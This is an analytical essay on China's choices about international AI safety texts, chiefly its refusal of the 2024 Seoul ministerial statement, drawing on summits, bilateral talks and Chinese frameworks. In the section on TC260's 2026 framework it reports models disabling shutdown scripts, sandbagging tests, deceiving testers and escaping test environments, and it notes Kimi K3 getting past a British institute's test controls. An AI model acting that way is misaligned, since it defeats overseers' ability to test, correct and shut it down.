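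Chinese experts were more explicit, as Concordia AI's survey of their views shows. Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, had urged cooperation on catastrophic risks in Munich that February. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a foreign policy think tank, warned that loss of control could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises. These views are not official policy, but Beijing evidently did not consider them too alarming to publish just before a summit.

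Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai favoured exchanging methods for evaluating models and reporting incidents, provided both sides did so. But she wrote that China would not accept "being folded passively into risk-assessment, technology-review or compliance frameworks" that the United States defined alone. A Chinese official might have had a similar objection to the Seoul plan for thresholds and evaluations. Cai is an academic writing two years later about different talks, so her remark makes this plausible but does not show that anyone in the government held that objection at the time.

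Bessent expected the talks to start within four to eight weeks, but they started after about four months. China's Ministry of Commerce announced in September that Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng had led a first dialogue on AI in New York, as part of the eighth round of trade talks. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) lists tariff cuts and new trade and investment councils among the round's other subjects. Because the same talks covered AI and tariffs, either side may concede on one to gain a concession on the other, which makes any agreement harder to interpret as a view about AI.

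Xi visited Washington later that week. He told Trump that the two countries had a responsibility to ensure that AI "is always under human control", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the presidents agreed on a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits, with another round in November, and on a communication channel for AI incidents.

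The two governments published separate versions of this agreement, both quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's State Council announced an "AI Dialogue" in otherwise almost identical wording. Trump uses "super intelligence" as a new name for AI in general, not for systems that surpass humans. The White House said both sides had agreed to use the label, ABC News reports, but the Chinese version does not include it.

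An agreement between two governments can be easier for Beijing than a summit declaration, partly because each government can publish its own account and choose its own terms. In Seoul there was a single text, and China could only decide whether to add its name.

On 28 September China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said that China was ready to continue its dialogue with America, and in the same statement stressed the UN's central role in governing AI. Beijing apparently sees no contradiction between the two. It objects to exclusive groups that are larger than a bilateral dialogue but smaller than the UN. On 16 November a reporter asked whether the American-led San Francisco Declaration on AI supply chains would affect the coming meeting between Xi and Trump. According to the ministry, its spokeswoman, Mao Ning, replied that nobody should form closed and exclusive "small circles" in AI, and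 that the two sides were in contact about the meeting.

The incident channel was still mostly a plan in November. Bessent said in a speech that it would let each side promptly warn the other about serious incidents, the Russian state agency Sputnik reported. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that neither government had said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. The two sides will have to decide which incidents are serious enough to report. If they do, China will have agreed with a foreign government on a kind of threshold. That agreement would be closer to the Seoul ministers' plan than anything China has endorsed so far.

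Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi called on the two countries to address AI's security risks together, while Trump opposed global rules that might hold the technology back. They agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Disputes over AI chips and export controls continued, Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

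The aggregator BigGo Finance, in *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), went further and reported an agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Without the official wording, we can't tell whether this was a commitment or a phrase from a press conference. The firmer results of 2026 are commitments to talk and to warn, which go beyond what China and the United States had in May 2024. Neither commitment requires China to test a model or hold one back.

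### Which features go with endorsement

The table lists these cases alongside the three summits. "Offered" means that other governments drafted the text and China could accept or reject it. At the UN, China could also negotiate the text.

| Text | Drafter | Forum | Risk language | China's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Offered to China** | | | | |
| Call to Action, February 2023 | Netherlands and South Korea | Military AI summit | General | Endorsed |
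| US political declaration on military AI, 2023 | United States | Open to all states | Principles for military use | Did not join |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Britain | AI summit | Catastrophic harm, in general terms | Endorsed |
| General Assembly resolution 78/265, March 2024 | United States | UN | General | Co-sponsored |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | South Korea and Britain | AI summit | Severe risks, in detail | Did not endorse |
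| Blueprint for Action, September 2024 | South Korea and co-hosts | Military AI summit | Human control of nuclear weapons, in the passage AFP quoted | Did not endorse |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | France | AI summit | Almost none | Endorsed |
| A Coruña declaration, February 2026 | Spain | Military AI summit | Principles for military use | Did not endorse |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | India | AI summit | None | Endorsed |
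| **Negotiated with one partner** | | | | |
| China–France declaration, May 2024 | Both | Bilateral | General | Agreed |
| Lima understanding, November 2024 | Both | Bilateral | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Agreed |
| US–China AI agreement, September 2026 | Both | Bilateral | "Risks and benefits"; incidents | Agreed |
| **Drafted by China** | | | | |
| General Assembly resolution 78/311, July 2024 | China | UN | Mainly about capacity building | Sponsor |
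| Action Plan, July 2025 | China | WAIC | Testing and emergency response | Host |
| Chair's statement, July 2026 | China | WAIC | Systemic risk; human control | Chair |

Only the nine texts offered to China give much evidence of what leads it to endorse one. China was bound to support its own drafts, and the public sees bilateral texts only when both governments have agreed to them. If China had refused a sentence about loss of control at the September 2026 talks in Washington, the two governments would have left it out, and nobody outside the talks would know.

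China endorsed five of the nine texts and stayed out of four. American support made no visible difference, since the United States supported four of the five texts that China endorsed and three of the four that it did not. China endorsed the only text from a UN forum, but it also endorsed four from elsewhere.

The generality of the texts fits China's choices better. All five texts China endorsed leave governments free to decide what to do, while the Seoul statement and the Blueprint, which it did not endorse, went into more detail than the texts it had endorsed earlier in the same series. The fit isn't perfect, because China also stayed out of the American political declaration and the A Coruña text, which consist largely of principles.

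China has also tended not to endorse texts that contain severe-risk language, which counts against the view that Beijing is comfortable with it. Of the texts China was offered and endorsed, only the Bletchley Declaration contains such language. The main evidence that Beijing is comfortable with it comes from that declaration and the Lima understanding, but both discuss the danger they address only briefly, and neither came with a procedure for measuring it.

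These cases are also the ones that attracted attention, often because China's choice surprised somebody, so they are not a random sample. A full list of the AI texts China has received would include many routine endorsements at UN agencies and regional meetings. Several of the nine cases are also connected. The same hosts recur, and Chinese diplomats who had stayed out of one Seoul text in May had a precedent when they received the next one in September.

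Military texts involve interests that have little to do with frontier AI. An army may want to keep its plans secret, avoid limits that a rival has not accepted or preserve its freedom to automate. The United States presumably had similar reasons when it also declined in A Coruña. Three of the four texts that China stayed out of are military. The fourth, the Seoul Ministerial Statement, is the only civilian text in the table that China could have endorsed but did not.

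## What Chinese institutions and companies did about frontier risk

Chinese companies, laboratories and regulators paid considerable attention to the dangers described in the Seoul ministers' statement, some of it before May 2024 and much more afterwards. This makes it less likely that Beijing stayed out of the statement because it did not believe in those dangers. Chinese institutions and companies were slower to accept thresholds that could stop a company from releasing a model.

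### One Chinese company in Seoul

On 21 May 2024, the day before the ministers adopted their text, 16 AI companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments had organised. The companies listed in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) include Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and one Chinese company, Zhipu AI.

The commitments are voluntary. Each company promised to assess the risks of its models throughout their life cycle, set thresholds for the most severe risks and explain how it would keep its models from crossing them, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Each was also to publish a safety framework on severe risks before the Paris summit. The companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not reduce its risks enough.

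Zhipu agreed to risk thresholds one day before the Chinese government did not join a ministerial statement that partly concerned them. Under the commitments, Zhipu sets the thresholds for its own models, whereas the ministers wanted governments to help identify them. Beijing could therefore let Zhipu make this promise without giving foreign officials any say over Chinese AI.

The pledge is also weak evidence of what the government thought, because Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, had already taken a public position. Sheehan (2024), of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, reports in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* that Zhang joined Chinese and Western scientists in March 2024 in recommending red lines that frontier developers should not cross. Singer (2025), also of Carnegie, writes in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with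 Western Companies on AI Promises* that the organisers had approached other Chinese companies before the summit, but only Zhipu signed there. Singer does not think the others necessarily lacked interest.

### The Chinese commitments of December 2024

Seven months after the Seoul summit, 17 Chinese companies signed their own Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a consortium guided by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, led the effort. Singer compared the Chinese commitments with the Seoul pledge and found similar and sometimes identical wording. He considers this good reason to believe the Seoul text inspired the Chinese one.

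| | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | Chinese commitments, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Organiser | British and South Korean governments | Chinese industry alliance under a ministry's guidance |
| Chinese signatories | Zhipu; later also MiniMax and 01.AI | 17, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu |
| Testing | Red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave | Red-teaming |
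| Openness | About models' capabilities, limits and risks | Much the same |
| Risk thresholds | The central commitment | Not a focus |
| Data, infrastructure and open-source models | Less detailed | Specific security measures |

The companies kept most of the Seoul commitments but dropped the emphasis on thresholds. Singer suggests that red lines may have seemed too restrictive when the government wanted AI to boost the economy and did not want to appear to overregulate.

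No foreign government helped write the December text, so its drafters had no need to protect Chinese models from foreign officials, but they still played down the thresholds. This makes it more likely that Chinese policymakers had domestic reasons to be wary of thresholds, whoever proposed them. It is reasonable to infer the government's views from the companies' here because the ministry backed the alliance and, according to Singer, the alliance's 2019 and 2020 recommendations became the basis for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

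### Testers but no institute

China had no AI safety institute when the Seoul ministers met, but some Chinese institutions were doing similar work. Brian Tse of Concordia AI told the ministers' session that at least one government-affiliated think tank and two government-funded laboratories in China were testing models for threats such as cyberattacks and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). He was referring to the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence.

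Some of these tests covered dangers on the ministers' list. The Shanghai laboratory's SALAD-Bench includes more than 200 questions on subjects such as biological and chemical harm, cyberattacks and psychological manipulation. Researchers at Tianjin University had written a test for "power-seeking" and "self-awareness" in language models. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), published eight days before the ministers met, describes both tests.

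Concordia AI also counted frontier safety papers on large models or AI for science in which Chinese authors had played a substantial part. It found nearly 15 a month over the previous six months, compared with six a month in the seven months before that. Most of the leading research groups were at universities, so the increase is better evidence about scientists than about the state. Chinese industry associations had also set up safety projects, but those dealt mainly with content and data security.

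CAICT or the Shanghai laboratory would have qualified as one of the "other relevant institutions" in the Seoul text, so the lack of an institute did not prevent China from endorsing. Beijing may have had more difficulty deciding which body would represent China. Sheehan wrote in August 2024 that several parts of the Chinese state were competing for leadership on AI governance, and that the government had made no official statement about creating an institute.

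Public discussion of a Chinese AI safety institute began just after the Seoul summit. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces the first sign of one to a conference in Beijing in June 2024, where several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea. In July, the Communist Party's leaders called for a system to supervise AI safety. Over the following months, groups in Beijing and Shanghai competed to become the national institute, and some set up websites claiming to represent it. If China had endorsed the Seoul statement in May, it would have agreed to a programme of joint work before its institutions had settled who would do it.

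### What CnAISDA can do

These rivalries ended in a coalition, CnAISDA, which its founders presented in Paris in February 2025. It brings together Tsinghua University, the two laboratories Tse had mentioned, CAICT and other existing bodies. Singer and colleagues point out that the government thereby avoided choosing among the rivals.

CnAISDA mainly represents China in talks with foreign institutes and, to a lesser extent, advises the government. It does not test models itself, although some of its members do. In mid-2025 it appeared to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own, while the British institute had more than 100 full-time staff and £50 million a year. Its website seemed to exist only in English. Singer and colleagues could not establish which ministry backed it.

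At the Paris launch, the organisers shared a document that is close to the Seoul ministers' plan. It gives the UN the central role in governance but also calls for AI safety institutes to share best practices and discuss common risks. It also calls for scientific agreement on red lines and for "early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans".

The Chinese version, which Singer and colleagues also reproduce, is slightly weaker because it calls for early warning (预警) about such systems but has no word for "threshold". Both versions include the catastrophic-risk language. The name also differs, with safety before development in English but after it in Chinese.

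The document shows that prominent Chinese experts, with some official backing, were willing to talk about catastrophic risk in front of foreigners nine months after Seoul. It is less clear that the government shared their concern. Singer and colleagues believe that the founders were sincerely worried, but that the state backed them mostly to gain a part in international discussions.

The other institutes had already begun to organise without China through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which grew out of the Seoul leaders' annex and had the American institute as its first chair. In 2025, Singer and colleagues treated CnAISDA as a possible partner for the foreign institutes but expected it to have trouble finding any that would test models with it. The US government had put one of CnAISDA's members, the Beijing Academy, on a trade blacklist, but Singapore had already worked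 with the academy on red-teaming.

### Chinese scientists and the International AI Safety Report

China also took part in the shared scientific work that governments had promised at Bletchley. After that summit, Britain appointed Yoshua Bengio to lead an expert review of the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. The interim version came out at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and the first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, followed in January 2025.

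Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences sat on the advisory panel as China's nominee. The scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin were senior advisers to the interim report, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI was on the writing team. Zeng and Yao had both warned publicly that AI could wipe out humanity.

Zeng remained involved through the report's 2025 edition, although China had not joined the Seoul text that supported the report by name. China therefore did not boycott the scientific work, which makes the report an even less likely reason for China's choice in Seoul. But nominating a scientist is a small commitment, since an adviser's opinion doesn't bind the government.

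According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, the contacts continued in July 2026, when Bengio and Chinese experts at a Shanghai forum discussed recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems.

### Loss of control in official guidance

The clearest official descriptions of frontier risk come from TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee. Its AI Safety Governance Framework is voluntary, but the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator, oversees the drafting. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the regulator uses the yearly updates to keep its influence while holding off on new binding laws.

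TC260 released the first version of the AI Safety Governance Framework on 9 September 2024 to carry out Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, as DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024) notes. The framework went further than the initiative, which had called only for people to keep control of AI. It described how future AI might obtain outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). It also covered the danger that AI could make biological and chemical weapons easier to produce.

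This was less than four months after the Seoul ministers named much the same dangers. Committees seldom produce such a document in a few weeks, so some of the drafting may have overlapped with the summit, but that is a guess.

The second version of the AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2025, adds the possibility that AI could suddenly become much more intelligent and then seek power. It also makes "preventing loss of control" a principle, which an expert commentary on the regulator's website explained as referring to risks to human survival. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, likewise found growing concern about loss of control and about the abuse of open-source models. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* describes a new scale of five risk levels, from low to "extremely serious". The level depends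 on where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it operates. These criteria are less specific than the capability thresholds that the Seoul ministers had in mind.

TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) on 14 September 2026. The drafters included the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and a technical centre of the internet regulator, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The framework's preface states that AI has begun to improve itself recursively, and calls for vigilance over whether its speed and direction will exceed what people can predict and control.

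The framework also supports work on common norms for catastrophic risk and refers to loss of control. The chair's statement at that summer's WAIC used neither term. The drafters were evidently free to use them in a technical document that contains no requests to other governments.

One passage covers models that bypass safeguards, take unauthorised permissions, deceive testers and hide what they can do. It cites industry reports that some models disabled the scripts meant to shut them down, deliberately performed badly in tests, or broke out of a test environment into real systems. Paragraph 1.4 of the Seoul ministers' statement had described similar behaviour as a possibility.

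Chinese guidance in 2026 therefore agrees with most of what the ministers wrote about loss of control. This does not show that Chinese officials agreed in 2024, when there were far fewer such incidents to cite. They may have changed their minds as the evidence grew, as officials elsewhere did.

### How high the risks rank

Other official documents focus less on frontier risk. TC260's September 2025 guidelines on responding to AI emergencies do not explicitly address frontier risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that TC260's 90-page study of AI agents lists 11 security threats but concentrates on everyday failures such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools.

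According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged that highly general AI could escape control but gave the risk medium-to-low priority because it thought this unlikely to happen soon. A government that shared this view could take the danger seriously and still see no urgent need to set thresholds within nine months. The same issue covers a Chinese white paper on arms control that warns about combining AI with chemicals that have both peaceful and military uses, but does not discuss biological weapons made with AI's help. Officials have paid less consistent attention to biological misuse than to loss of control, though Concordia AI reported in September 2026 that the regulator had now flagged both.

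The regulator has also begun to apply some of these ideas. Under joint guidelines of May 2026, developers should get better at detecting and stopping improper behaviour by AI agents, and users should keep the final decision. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, according to The Straits Times. Chinese standards allow developers to commission third-party safety assessments and provide for outside bodies to test open models. Beijing therefore accepts external evaluation when its own standards govern it.

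### What developers had done by 2026

Concordia AI runs the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which evaluates models independently. Its report for the first quarter of 2026 found that safeguards against misuse had improved while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August, Concordia AI reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

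These headline results concern frontier models in general, and they measure the models more than how careful their developers were. Concordia AI's newsletters on Chinese developers give a more favourable impression. In autumn 2026 the newsletters covered a new safety department at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and DeepSeek's efforts to stop agents from gaming their tasks. Other editions covered the staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 model and limits on cyberattack abilities in Moonshot's Kimi. Chinese companies had evidently begun to take precautions, but a few examples don't show how common these are or how well they work.

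The Straits Times reports that in August 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 got past the controls of a British AI Security Institute test environment, so the need for precautions is no longer theoretical. The episode also shows that foreign testers can examine Chinese models even though China did not join the Seoul text.

### Whose safety?

All of this evidence depends on the Chinese term 安全 (*anquan*), which is hard to translate because it means both "safety" and "security". It can refer to the risk of an AI escaping human control, hackers breaking into a server, or a chatbot saying something the Communist Party dislikes.

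Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and political language, thinks Western analysts have mistaken political control for a shared concern about catastrophe. He especially criticises Singer's reading of the December 2024 commitments. Ten of the 17 signatories helped to write standards that the internet regulator released in March 2025, in which red-teaming serves a quite different purpose from preventing catastrophe. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, update it monthly and guard against 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values".

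Colville also asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named none and praised the government's work for ethnic minorities. Alibaba's model recommended some, along with official initiatives. A company that promises "safety" tests in China may well mean tests for this sort of answer.

His argument is strongest on enforcement. Developers must register a model with the regulator and meet its content standards before legally launching it, while most of TC260's writing on loss of control is advice. The framework itself uses "safety" in several senses. Version 3.0 lists illegal output and foreign export controls among its safety risks, and calls promoting innovation the first priority. Security officials also use the word for protection against American AI. In September 2026, the minister of state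 security, Chen Yixin, warned that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could endanger China's critical infrastructure.

Political censorship cannot explain why a Chinese document would discuss AI that copies itself or models that deceive their testers. Sheehan makes a similar point about the party's July 2024 call for AI safety oversight, which appears in a passage on public safety, after food, medicines and biosecurity, while a separate section deals with online content. Chinese documents are therefore good evidence of concern about frontier risk when they describe such dangers in detail, but not when they only promise "safety".

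### What Chinese leaders had said before Seoul

The safety framework, CnAISDA and the industry commitments all came after May 2024, so they cannot prove what officials believed when they received the Seoul statement. Earlier remarks are better evidence of this, though there are fewer of them.

In January 2024, four months before the Seoul summit, Premier Li Qiang answered a question at Davos by discussing red lines that AI must not cross if the world is to avoid existential risks, according to Concordia AI. Soon afterwards Foreign Minister Wang Yi called for human control, risk assessment and AI that people can better understand and predict. Chinese scholars had also included special oversight of the most general models in their proposals for a national AI law, although their drafts had no official status.

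Li's remark makes it hard to believe that Beijing stayed out of the Seoul statement because it dismissed the risks altogether. But he was answering a question in front of foreign business leaders, and may have been more concerned than the officials who handled the Seoul text, or more diplomatic. Sheehan is similarly cautious about what the Bletchley endorsement shows, since China also had reason to fear being excluded from international discussions.

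## Competing explanations of the three choices

By May 2024 China's premier had spoken publicly about red lines that AI must not cross, so indifference is unlikely to explain why China stayed out of the Seoul ministers' statement. Six other explanations are worth testing:

- Commitment: Beijing accepts general warnings but avoids thresholds, outside evaluation and shared test data.
- Forum: it avoids texts from clubs that exclude it and prefers those tied to the UN.
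- Rivalry: American export controls and relations with Washington and Seoul decided what it would agree to.
- Capacity and procedure: it had no safety institute, sent a junior delegation or ran out of time to clear the text.
- Reputation: endorsing is a cheap way to look responsible, especially when the United States abstains.
- Risk wording: it objects to catastrophic-risk language itself.

The commitment and forum explanations fit the three choices best, and no public evidence favors one over the other. Hardly anyone has written specifically about the Seoul choice. Most of the analysts and former officials below were explaining Chinese AI diplomacy in general, so applying their views to Seoul is an inference.

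### Dislike of the words

Beijing endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, which has the strongest warning about catastrophic risk of the three texts. A simple objection to such language therefore doesn't explain its choices, because that objection would have led Beijing to stay out at Bletchley and Seoul and endorse only the Paris text.

A narrower version is that Beijing could accept a vague word like "catastrophic" but disliked the Seoul ministers' example, a model that helps non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons. Matt Sheehan of Carnegie suggested a possible reason in *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a May 2026 ChinaTalk podcast. He said Chinese officials have long been more sceptical of this danger than Americans, perhaps because China doesn't feel besieged by foreign terrorists, an idea he called "half-baked". Julian Gewirtz, a former senior director for China on the US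 National Security Council, thought this explanation was wrong. In his view, the Communist Party plans for the worst case more than any other regime, and its relative calm comes from assumptions about how much AI adds to existing weapons capabilities.

Both men describe the Chinese government as less worried about AI-made weapons than Washington was. That might explain why China would not propose a sentence about such weapons, but it doesn't explain well why China was the only government on the Japanese list of those present that did not endorse one.

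The vocabulary was also familiar in Beijing. Matt Clifford, who prepared the Bletchley summit as Rishi Sunak's "sherpa" (the official who negotiates for a leader in advance), went there to discuss the summit. He recalls in ChinaTalk's March 2024 interview, *Matt Clifford*, that a presentation at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence covered autonomous replication and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The Seoul ministers named several of the same dangers in May 2024. The academy is a state-backed laboratory rather than a ministry, so Clifford's memory is better evidence about Chinese researchers than about the diplomats who handled the Seoul text.

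### A cheap way to look responsible

Gewirtz's testimony about the Biden years somewhat supports the reputation explanation. When the Americans tried to put AI safety on the agenda for Biden and Xi, Beijing at first gave them "the cold shoulder". It felt that the request came amid growing competition over AI, and it was unhappy about export controls. Beijing later changed its approach, though Gewirtz leaves open whether the Americans "wore them down or won them over". He says the Chinese realised that the world was looking to the two most powerful countries for leadership and that talking had little downside.

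Gewirtz gives no dates, but the Geneva talks of May 2024 came out of the presidents' meeting in San Francisco in November 2023, so Beijing must have dropped its early coolness towards the subject by then, at about the time of Bletchley. That coolness therefore can't explain what it did in Seoul six months later. Gewirtz was also describing talks between two governments, not summit declarations.

Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, suggested that joining safety discussions might at least give China time to develop its own AI, according to Henshall (2023) in *Why China’s Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*.

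If endorsement has few drawbacks and looks good, China should have endorsed all three texts. This explanation fits Bletchley and Paris but not Seoul, where China stood out by not endorsing. Its defenders could reply that endorsing the Seoul statement had greater drawbacks than endorsing the other two, but they would then need a second explanation to identify those drawbacks.

Paris is supposed to be the best case for the reputation explanation, because China ended up on a list that the United States had refused to join. That only works as a motive if Beijing knew of the refusal, or expected it, when it decided. The public timetable leaves this open:

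- On 7 February 2025 the Chinese foreign ministry said it hoped to build consensus in Paris.
- On the evening of 10 February, Vice President Vance left the official dinner at the Élysée just before Zhang Guoqing spoke, Worldcrunch reported.
- On 11 February Vance gave his speech. Confirmation that the United States would not sign came afterwards, according to the Irish Examiner's *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI*. The list of endorsers, with China on it, came out the same day.

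Governments usually decide on such texts before their delegations travel, and the EU had approved the Paris declaration on 6 February. If Beijing kept a similar timetable, it decided before the American refusal was public. It may still have expected the refusal, since Washington could have raised objections during the drafting and the French hosts could have passed them on. Vance's walkout is not evidence either way, because it was a snub to China unrelated to the text. There is no evidence that Beijing knew, and it had little need to know, because the French text suited it so well.

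Chinese state media publicized the contrast between China, which signed the Paris declaration, and the United States and Britain, which did not. CGTN's *Why won't U.S., UK sign AI pact despite criticism* (2025) named both countries in its headline two days later. But when the United States declined to endorse the declaration at the military AI summit in A Coruña a year later, China could have stood out again by endorsing it, and it also declined.

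### No institute and no settled view

One of the six explanations is that China's choices depended on its institutional capacity and on procedure. This fits all three choices. China signed the Bletchley Declaration, which did not require it to create any new institutions. It did not sign the Seoul statement, which gave safety institutes a large role when China had none. By the time China signed the Paris statement, Chinese organisations had formed the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA).

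This explanation is weak in its details. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda endorsed the ministers' text without having an institute, and Japan endorsed it despite sending a junior delegate. Shortage of time is not a convincing reason either. The EU consulted its 27 member states in the two weeks before the summit, and China had just concluded a declaration on AI with France, so Chinese officials were able to get such a text approved that spring. If they missed the deadline in Seoul, they had months to join late.

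A better version of this explanation is that Beijing lacked a policy, rather than an institute or a signature, and that the domestic debate was still new. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the presence of prominent Chinese figures at Bletchley and other international forums helped legitimise AI safety as a possible policy priority in China. Sheehan told ChinaTalk that he had asked people involved in the September 2025 version of China's AI safety framework what its new passages on misuse and loss of control meant. They said that these subjects were on the agenda, but that they did not yet know what they thought about them.

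Officials who had no settled view in September 2025 are unlikely to have had one 16 months earlier. A government without a settled view would have had good reason to avoid the Seoul statement, which planned threshold proposals within nine months. The capacity explanation is similar here to the commitment explanation, since under both, Beijing avoided the Seoul text because of the specific work in it. But under the capacity explanation, China should become more willing to join such statements as it makes up its mind, whereas under the commitment explanation it should not, because it wants to keep other countries away from its companies' models.

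### Chips and Washington

China and the United States held talks in Geneva eight days before the Seoul ministers adopted their statement. Keaten and Chan (2024) reported for the Associated Press, in *In first AI dialogue, US cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China*, that the Americans raised "the misuse of AI" by China and others, and the Chinese rebuked them for "restrictions and pressure". According to Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, the American side wanted to discuss extreme risks in detail, the Chinese side wanted export controls lifted, and a trade of "chips for safety" was rejected in 2024.

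According to the rivalry explanation, Beijing took this attitude to Seoul as well. If it saw its cooperation on safety as something to trade for concessions, it had no reason to offer that cooperation a week later in a text that the United States supported and that offered no relief from chip export controls.

Chinese commentators still voice the suspicion behind this. Concordia AI reported that Cai Cuihong of Fudan University warned in May 2026 that AI security should not become "an all-purpose justification" for treating civilian AI and open-source models as security matters. A September 2026 column in the Jewish World Review cites Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, as warning that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise.

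Bletchley is a serious problem for the explanation based on anger over US chip controls. The United States tightened those controls on 17 October 2023, and China's foreign ministry protested. Two weeks later China endorsed the Bletchley Declaration alongside the United States. In March 2024, with the controls still in force, China co-sponsored the American resolution at the UN.

Britain's experience is similar. An insider's account on ConservativeHome (2025) describes Chinese negotiation as "always transactional". A British visit to Beijing was repeatedly on and off because the Chinese made clear that Britain's handling of "awkward" matters had consequences. The last Conservative government was raising the treatment of the Uyghurs, the new laws in Hong Kong and the imprisonment of the publisher Jimmy Lai. Beijing may well have retaliated elsewhere, since Sunak never met Xi face to face, but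 it still endorsed the Bletchley declaration.

Clifford's version emphasizes confidence more than anger. Before Bletchley, he said, China "felt very behind", and the export controls seemed to be working. By March 2024 Huawei's chips were closer to their American rivals than people had expected, and confidence had returned to the Chinese AI industry. He did not know whether Britain would have got even its mild declaration if Bletchley had taken place in May, though he wondered whether he was being too pessimistic.

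Clifford said this ten weeks before the Seoul summit, which makes it more valuable than an explanation devised afterwards. Drexel had made a related point in November 2023, suggesting that China might want stricter international safety rules if its leaders thought they could not keep up with the United States. But Clifford doubted that China would endorse even a thin text, and in Paris it endorsed a very thin one, soon after DeepSeek's success had made its industry even more confident. His theory fits Paris only if the content of the declaration also mattered, because the Paris text contained almost nothing on safety.

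South Korea's role as host explains little about China's choice in Seoul. Premier Li Qiang arrived there for another summit within days of the ministers' session, so relations were not at a low point. In August 2025, ministers from APEC, a group of Pacific economies that includes China, adopted a joint statement on digital technology and AI in the Korean city of Incheon (APEC, 2025). The Korean science minister chaired the meeting. The statement was mainly about growth and responsible use, so it shows only that a Korean venue did not keep China from agreeing to one on AI.

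### Whose text was it?

Chinese officials and scholars have complained about exclusive groups for years. Cai made openness one of her three conditions for working with the United States on AI, and warned against a "closed club" of technological powers that leaves out the Global South. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) conclude in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that China wants to build an alternative set of institutions for governing AI.

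The simple form of the forum explanation does not explain China's choice at Bletchley. Britain held a session for like-minded governments there too, and the declaration barely mentions the UN, but China still endorsed it.

Clifford's interview suggests a way to repair the explanation. He said the organisers planned Bletchley in two layers, a "truly global" one that they expected to be thin and an "intra-West" one that by March 2024 was "quite thick and getting thicker". At Bletchley, the governments in the Western layer had their own document, the statement on safety testing, which they kept separate from the declaration that China endorsed.

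In Seoul the two layers overlapped, because the ministers' statement reused material on evaluations and safety institutes from the Western layer's texts. Beijing might tolerate a Western group meeting alongside the summit and still refuse to endorse that group's programme. That would account for all three choices. However, this version of the explanation was devised to fit the three summits, so it can't be tested against them.

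An initiative launched in July 2026 offers some independent support. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-affiliated think tank, launched it at a summit run by the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. The initiative concerned the evaluation of large AI models and called on organisations worldwide to pool their evaluation capabilities and benchmarking resources, Tanner and colleagues report. This is close to what the Seoul ministers wanted their institutes to do. The main differences were the UN setting and the Chinese convenor.

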